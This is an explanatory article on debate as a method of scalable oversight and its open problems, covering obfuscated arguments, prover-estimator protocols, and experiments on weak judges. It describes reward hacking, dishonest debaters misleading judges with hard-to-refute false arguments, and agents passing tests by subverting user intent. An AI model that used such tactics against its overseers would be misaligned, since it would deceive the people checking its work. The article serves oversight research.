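# Criticisms and open problems of Google DeepMind's debate-based amplified oversight

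## How debate is meant to work, and DeepMind's case for it

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them. Two AIs argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, whose verdict determines each AI's reward. Google DeepMind pursues debate as its main form of amplified oversight, its term for using AI to help people supervise AI outputs they could not judge unaided. Other researchers often call this "scalable oversight". *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the safety team's recent work, explains that the team uses a different name because it wants to supervise any single situation well, which is a separate task from supervising very many of them.

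### The oversight problem

Developers commonly finish training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a judge (a person or another model) scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the judge cannot tell good work from bad, the model will drift towards whatever the judge mistakes for quality. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a DeepMind experiment with AI judges, the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) People will be weaker judges in this sense when they score any AI more capable than they are.

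DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives the example of an AI that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the text does what the client wanted, so having them score even one contract would be too expensive. But a second AI that specialises in finding flaws could point to a few bad lines, which a person could check quickly. Under the plan, the resulting feedback should be as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited time to reflect.

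The idea of making the AIs argue is older. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it while working at OpenAI, and they arrived at it by sorting tasks according to how much help the judge needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. Past that point a person can neither do the task nor judge the result, and an AI that points out flaws would help. But the alleged flaw may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate is where this regress ends up. (Irving still works on the problem. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, recorded a public debate on scalable oversight from August 2026 between the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Irving, by then chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.)

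### One debate and its score

Under the 2018 rules, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Once the debaters have learned to play well in training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the rest of the debate.

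DeepMind has also used a lopsided version, in which one player, the generator, gives an answer and the other, the critic, attacks it. In the contract example, the generator submits its draft. The critic replies that a clause on page 1,412 leaves the client liable for losses the client had asked to exclude, and quotes the clause. The generator may get a turn to respond, perhaps by citing a definition elsewhere that narrows the clause. The judge then reads the clause, the complaint and the response, and votes for one side without reading the whole contract.

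An AI judge can vote many times on the same exchange, since its outputs vary by chance. If 6 of 8 sampled votes favour the generator, which is the first player, it scores 6/8 = 0.75 and its critic scores 0.25. If the critic had found a flaw that won it six votes, the scores would be reversed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives the general form of this rule, in which the first player's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts and the second player's is one minus that probability. Eight votes give only a rough estimate of that probability (the standard error is about 0.15 if the true value is 0.75), but the noise averages out over many debates.

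The two payoffs always sum to one, so a player can gain only what the other loses. This gives the critic a motive to expose the generator's mistakes instead of covering for them. The payoffs depend only on the votes, not on the truth, so the case for debate rests on a claim about which arguments win votes.

### Why honesty might win

Irving and colleagues claimed that in the debate game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to refute only one. If this is right, lying loses more often than it wins, and debaters that learn from their results will stop lying.

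The prediction concerns the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The rules don't force either debater to lie, and both may argue for the same answer. They also hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would come close to such an equilibrium, as it had produced superhuman play in Go. And they wanted the resulting agents to be about as capable as AIs trained with no safety measures, because developers might otherwise not use the method. All of this depends on the central claim, which they called an empirical matter for any particular setting.

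Their toy example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge might have been sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. Switching to Hawaii halfway through would not help Alice, since it would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

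The judge hears one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The path is informative because each debater chose the best branch it could find on each of its turns. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's move but can watch two masters play out the game and count the score at the end.

They also gave the intuition a mathematical counterpart, from the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Replace the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Give the debaters unlimited computing power. On its own, the judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a single adviser hands it a proof to check, it can settle those in NP. Every extra round of argument and reply takes it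 further, and with a polynomial number of rounds it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is the judge and the x's are the debaters' statements. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge finds for her.

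Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. No judge could count them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it in the same way, Bob picks again, and after a hundred such steps a single number remains. The judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, she wins whatever Bob picks. If she lied, Bob can keep picking a half with a false count until the judge's test of the last number shows that her claim about it is false.

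Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only", since no practical learning method will reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that a weak judge need not limit what training can achieve. In the example, though, Bob has to know which half is false. Unlimited computing power guarantees that he does, but a real AI may not know.

The 2018 paper contains one formal experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, where a win meant beating all nine wrong digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain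 depended on making the dishonest debater commit to a wrong digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could adapt its claim during the debate, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This is evidence that honesty can have an advantage, though the game somewhat favored honesty. Debaters could choose pixels that misled the judge, but they could not fake a pixel. They also found their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, which is closer to the optimal play in the theory than anything a language model learns to do.

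### Why DeepMind chose debate

By 2024 Google DeepMind counted amplified oversight among its safety team's three big bets of the previous eighteen months, and the 2025 plan said the team would focus its amplified oversight work on debate. The plan builds up to debate from a simpler method, in which an AI shows human raters its criticisms of an output. These criticisms help raters find mistakes, but a rater may be unable to tell whether a criticism is accurate. The natural remedy is to let another AI argue against it.

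The plan favours debate over the alternatives partly because its theory lets researchers study some aspects of the problem before superhuman AI exists, and they can test others on current language models. The main alternative is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers accept that the supervision is flawed and try to train a strong model so that it still learns what its weak supervisor intended. DeepMind's team was more hopeful about improving the supervision than about understanding and controlling how a model generalises from bad supervision. This is a sensible way to choose a research programme, but it only compares debate with other unproven methods and doesn't show whether debate is good enough.

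DeepMind also has a more immediate motive. Its blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses tasks too fuzzy for a program to grade, where developers use an AI judge to provide the reward. According to the post, convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the task correctly. Even coding is partly fuzzy, because an agent can pass the tests by subverting what the user asked for. The team uses AI judges mainly to speed up research. It has said it expects to use human judges when it aligns a model in practice, and would want much more validation before using AI judges instead.

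DeepMind's researchers intend debate to get an AI to report what it knows, and it cannot correct a mistake that both debaters share. In the comments under the 2024 summary, a reader imagined an inventor who convinces your boss that a box produces electricity for ever, while you struggle to explain why it cannot. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the two debaters are meant to be copies of the same AI with the same information, so the inventor's opponent should know how the trick works and can expose it. Debate will not help if the inventor sincerely believes in the box, but the team member put that case out of scope because the goal is "the best answer given the AI's knowledge, not the true answer".

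### Does the method assume what it is supposed to produce?

When DeepMind's team posted the 2025 plan on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Michael Thiessen commented that he could not see how anybody expected amplified oversight to work. It seemed to him to assume alignment in many places. For instance, he said, it supposes that developers can give a judge or a debater the goal of getting to the truth, but if they knew how to do that, they would hardly need the debate.

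One of the plan's authors replied that, for the debaters, this has the method backwards. The designers set up a game in which honesty is the winning move, and the debaters need only be capable and play to win. Theorems about such games come close to showing that this works. But the author conceded that the theorems often show that honesty is "always a winning move", not that it is the only one, and that what reinforcement learning finds in practice can differ from a game's equilibrium.

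The first concession matters because a theorem can guarantee an honest debater a score of at least one half in a symmetrical debate without ruling out a dishonest strategy that also secures one half. The rewards would then not favour honesty, and training could settle on either strategy. The second matters because even a game whose only equilibrium is honest would prove little about a model whose training did not reach that equilibrium.

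The two were closer on the question of the judge. The author agreed that the method assumes a judge who wants the truth, and did not find this a terrible assumption. Thiessen accepted it for a human judge but called it wild for an AI. He also doubted the plan's suggestion that the previous, already aligned generation of AI could judge the next, because he thinks no fully aligned model exists and expects each generation to be at most as well aligned as the one before. The author thought alignment could get better or worse between generations. It could improve because a more powerful model is better at finding inputs that would make a model misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on more of them.

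More broadly, Thiessen complained that debate looks like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "with extra steps". He argued that RLHF already fails because it hides bad behaviour without making a model care about anyone's intent. The author replied that RLHF does currently work. Thiessen called this the real crux, and they did not resolve it in the thread. He had also said that no result on present systems could persuade him that debate would keep working for superhuman ones.

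The author has the stronger argument on the narrower charge, since the debaters don't have to be made to value truth. Debate instead assumes that the rules of the game will favour true arguments. Critics have raised three main objections to the method: that some false arguments are too hard to refute, that judges favour persuasive arguments over true ones, and that training on debates would not make a model safe.

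## The objection that some false arguments are too hard to refute

The 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie assumes that the opponent can find the false part. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a competent opponent often can't. They had been testing the 2018 rules in debates between people on physics problems, and had changed the rules each time dishonest debaters found a way round them. For instance, they made both sides list explicit claims and argue about one claim at a time, to stop debaters from dodging questions. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

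### An error that neither side can find

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
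2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably tell, here and at every later split, could factor the number, and no known method does that in a practical amount of time. So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. The judge now has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but cannot point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

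A judge who checks 10 randomly chosen steps of a 1,000-step argument has a 1% chance of finding the error if only one step is wrong, and about a 65% chance of finding at least one if 100 are wrong. Spot checks therefore work for arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong, but they rarely catch the error when a single wrong step is enough to invalidate the argument.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following the proof, so if the opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. Their physics problems worried them more, because they could apparently write obfuscated arguments for all the problems they had studied and saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

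Their recipe starts with an answer that the debater has to defend, true or not. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

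A version in formal logic shows how quickly a debater can spread an error across many assertions. Let F be the false conclusion and A some statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. If the debater splits each assertion again, using a new 50% statement each time, there are four assertions, of which exactly one is false, each with probability 1/4. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and any one of them is 99.9% likely to be true.

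A long honest argument can look much like a false one that is too hard to refute. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest answers to their physics problems as trees of subclaims, a tree had about 30 entries before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in an individual entry, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

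### Why limited computing power matters

The 2018 theory avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had extended the result beyond PSPACE to problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, by letting each debater cross-examine a saved copy of the other. They did not expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that a capable AI would have concepts good enough to find the parts of an enormous argument that mattered and examine only those.

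They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can only do polynomial amounts of computation, debate can verify only the answers to problems in a class called MA. For these problems, someone can write a proof of polynomial length that a judge can check in polynomial time using random numbers. This means debate can verify a fragile argument only if the debaters could go through all of it.

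Much of what experts know is hard to set out as an argument that others can check. A physicist may be 90% sure of an answer because a certain approach has worked on hundreds of similar problems, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Much of an AI's knowledge also comes from patterns in data. A debater may need to turn a quick, reliable judgement into a very long chain of elementary steps, and its intuitions may not help it find an error in such a chain. The objection can hold even for competent debaters, because knowing an answer and finding the flaw in an argument against it are different skills.

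### Writing the whole argument out

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then all at Google DeepMind, gave the first formal reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning in a form that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails here because Bob can go through every step and predict what a person would say about it. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

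One limitation is that somebody has to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 forum post by the same group, discusses this problem. If an AI has learned a shortcut from its entire training dataset, a version of the argument that a person could check may be far too long to write.

Recursion is the natural way to shorten the debate, but it works only if Bob knows which step to pick. Suppose an AI reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob picks one of the AI's steps and Alice expands only that one, they need 2,000. But Alice can choose steps that neither of them can evaluate, and then Bob has to check everything again.

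The post proposed letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to have answered. In the RSA case, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice for the factors of the product. Since he knows the factors, he can expose her if she lies. In general, this requires Bob to make up questions with known answers that Alice can't tell from real ones. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography, a type of puzzle where it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution. A reader asked why the fresh copy wouldn't answer "I don't know". A co-author replied that this answer would count against Alice only if the two problems were of related difficulty, and that they did not know how to formalise that or how to make the protocol work.

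### Replacing the flaw with a probability

A year later, the group changed Bob's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob now only has to assign sensible probabilities to where the flaw might be, rather than find it.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
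2. Alice calls Bob's estimate too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's first estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
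5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it. At the end a human judges the last subclaim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 30% probability and Alice says that is too low. If his estimates for the subclaims then imply 70%, she wins 0.4 times the stake. The stake grows by a fixed factor every round, so the last round, which a person judges, has the largest stake.

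Now suppose Alice lies and obfuscates by splitting a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it. This fits his view that the main claim is false, and it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

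The paper's soundness theorem generalises this. Soundness means that a debater cannot gain by defending a false answer. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that gives probabilities she cannot distinguish from the true ones, so she cannot predict the direction of his errors. If she always lies, her expected reward is close to zero.

### Why honest Alice needs a stable argument

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, so Alice is right, but Bob insists that her main claim is false. He again says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His numbers are consistent, and he has gone from being completely wrong about the main claim to being wrong by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. If he does this again in the next round, the error falls to one point.

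To rule this out, the theorem assumes stability, meaning that an argument's conclusion does not flip when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. For example, if the probability of each of five independent subclaims falls from 90% to 80%, the probability of a conclusion that needs all five falls from 59% to 33%, while that of a conclusion that needs any three of them falls from 99% to 94%.

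Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε, even when the errors are correlated. If all five subclaims are true, ρ is 5 for the conclusion that needs all of them and 5/3 for the one that needs any three. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

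The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round so that a dishonest Bob loses more than he gains. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of subclaims, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, followed by 1 for the human verdict. Suppose Bob misstates the main claim by 80 points. To stay consistent, he must misstate some subclaim by at least 20 points, and Alice picks that one. In the next round he needs an error of at least 5 points, and after that 1.25. His error can shrink by a factor of four each round, but the stake grows by the same factor, so his error times the stake never falls below 0.0125. He loses at least that much when the human judges the last claim. The lie cut Alice's initial reward by only about 0.003, so he would have done better to tell the truth.

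This gives completeness, which means that an honest debater with a true answer can win. If an honest Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can get an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) with d rounds, or 1/256 in this example.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it establishes only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs his strategy by a procedure that consults the true answers at every step, so nobody could actually run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The guarantee also covers the average question and not every single one. (A revised version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem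 of the original preprint.)

### Barnes's assessment

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but found the paper's title a bit misleading and didn't think the work should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thinks the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the difficulty was telling certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated gives soundness, but it also throws out honest arguments that are long and fragile.

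The paper and the post about it largely support Barnes. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The paper concedes that some questions will stay out of reach even when both debaters know the answer, because the prover knows only a fragile argument for it. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but the judge has to know that the evidence is independent. Mathematical proofs are usually not stable, since one wrong step can ruin them, so the paper suggests using proofs that a computer can check. A month earlier, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among its requirements.

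Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a more robust argument. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the original experiments may have relied too little on independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be.

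The theorem also requires the two debaters to know the same things. A reader asked what would stop Alice from hiding a flaw that she could see and Bob could not. Irving answered that the debaters should be similar models, and that Bob should have access to Alice's thoughts or context. He expected that a stronger or very different Alice would find arguments that Bob could not defend against. Copies of one model can meet this condition, but a weaker, more trusted model could not safely take Bob's place.

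### A limit on better rules

In October 2026, a group including Brown-Cohen improved on the protocol and showed how little room for improvement remains. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can respond to Alice's subclaims in one of two ways. He can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or he can pick a subclaim at random, using weights he calculates from the argument's structure.

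Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, so checking one at random exposes her at least 25% of the time. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, Bob might have to check all 50, but the rules don't let her rely on such a narrow margin. Over three rounds with ρ = 4, a liar loses with probability at least 1/64, so repeating the debate about 300 times catches 99% of liars. Checking every claim, with 99 subclaims per round, would require about 970,000 checks.

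Under the new protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. In the 2025 paper, an average-case guarantee was assumed to be the best possible. But the new protocol handles exactly the same stable problems as the old one, and Li and colleagues proved that this limit holds for any protocol in which Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Bob and the judge then need on the order of ρ^d verdicts to check an argument reliably. For a one-round argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. Within this model, the proof confirms Barnes and Christiano's worry about fragile arguments.

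The theorem does not rule out every solution. A claim with a fragile argument may also have a stable one. The rules might rely on Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or on some assumption about how human judgement works. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, but according to Li and colleagues its guarantees need either a similar kind of robustness or extra algebraic structure in the judgements.

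The judge's time is a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of a debate the judge must read grows only logarithmically. But that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the realistic case of limited computing power remains open. It is also unclear how often AI debaters would run into obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

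## The objection that judges favour persuasive arguments over true ones

Even if an honest debater can find the flaw in every false argument, the judge may vote for the wrong side. Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, which may be a confident answer or one that matches what the judge already believed. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed assessing a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

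One reply is that both debaters can exploit the same weakness. If the judge likes long answers, both sides will write long answers and the preference will favour neither. But some biases favour a conclusion, whoever argues for it. If a judge finds cheerful conclusions more plausible, a debater defending a gloomy truth starts at a disadvantage they may not be able to overcome. Most research on how often judges go wrong has used models that were prompted to debate but not trained to win.

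### DeepMind's 2024 experiments

Most early tests relied on information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. Typically the debaters had read a short story and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for an answer unopposed. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always trusts the consultant will be correct half the time. Consultancy represents a bad case of RLHF, in which the judge hears only the model's side.

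In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes hiring half of New York University's debate team for an experiment in which human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) then found that language models could play the debaters and that, contrary to what the objection predicts, making them more persuasive made judges more accurate.

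In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) asked whether the benefit would remain if the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge. In five, nothing was hidden, and the subjects included mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The remaining task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

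Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Consultancy is a weak baseline, so each judge also answered without help. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma did better with a debate than without help. On the five text tasks with no hidden article, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate (p = 0.037, meaning that if debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time). The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), and debate made both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. On the image task, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

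The hidden-article results probably overstate what argument contributes. A program checked every quotation against the article, so debaters could choose misleading passages but could not pass off invented ones as genuine. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the earlier story experiments, judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. In their own experiments, all the judges did best when they read the article. Debate gave judges facts they lacked, which it could not do on the other tasks because nothing was hidden from the judge.

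The team also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge had failed to act on it. This is direct evidence for the objection, since refuting the lie was not enough to win these debates. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked a convenient reading.

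Some of the results favoured debate. When the AI could choose which answer to defend and chose the wrong one, judges caught the mistake far more often in a debate than in a consultancy, though they were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice. Every debater model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth. But more persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly, and mainly on the hidden-article tasks. Debaters that wrote four arguments and submitted the most persuasive one won more often, but the judge did not become significantly more accurate.

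Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic. They suspected that developers had tuned their judges to answer questions rather than assess debates. But developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have handicapped the dishonest side.

### When a critic helps

Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved each problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy, because the proposer never has to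 defend an answer it rejects.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no detectable effect on the other two. The 7-point gain comes from rerunning one pairing with a simpler prompt; its gain with the original prompt was 14 points. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This correction is the more valuable one for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

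Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only if the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without a critic, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Where debate helped, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts the team reviewed. In one of the two pairings where it failed to help, which used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one, so a critic can make a judge less careful. In both of these pairings the critic was also no better than the judge, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

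Their forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, bringing the count to five successes in eight pairings. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer's defence, no critic | One critique, no rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
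| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

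In the first three rows, debate also beat showing the judge the solution with no argument by at least 15 points, whereas the 2024 study had found little or no advantage in that comparison. The gpt-oss mathematics result counts as a success because debate beat the proposer's one-sided defence, but it is weaker than it looks because the judge did just as well with the solution alone.

Rebuttals made almost no difference in the original three successful pairings, where judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. In the theory, long exchanges in which each reply narrows the dispute let a weak judge decide questions beyond its own ability. These experiments show only that a good critic helps. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* does report a benefit from rebuttals,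 in a small test of 10 coding questions. Choosing the proposer's most convincing answer out of as many as 20 made the judge's verdicts more favourable and the answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal round raised accuracy further.

Michael objected in the comments that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and was closer to a grader with extra scaffolding. The critic was free to agree, and both debaters could read the reasoning behind its decision. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards a judge for giving a balanced mix of verdicts even when they are random. The team agreed that its debates were not adversarial. It answered the concern about macro-F1 well, showing that all five successes held up under a measure that scores random guessing at zero and that plain accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

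More worryingly, in the strong Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that fall must reflect harder questions, since critics err more often on those. But the team suspects that judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. A judge that defers in this way does well when critics are honest but has little protection against a dishonest one.

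### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

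People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after talking to a consultant. Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the debate condition had 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people guessing again. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing again would not be expected to raise its accuracy.

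People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. When they were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments reached that threshold. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no improvement.

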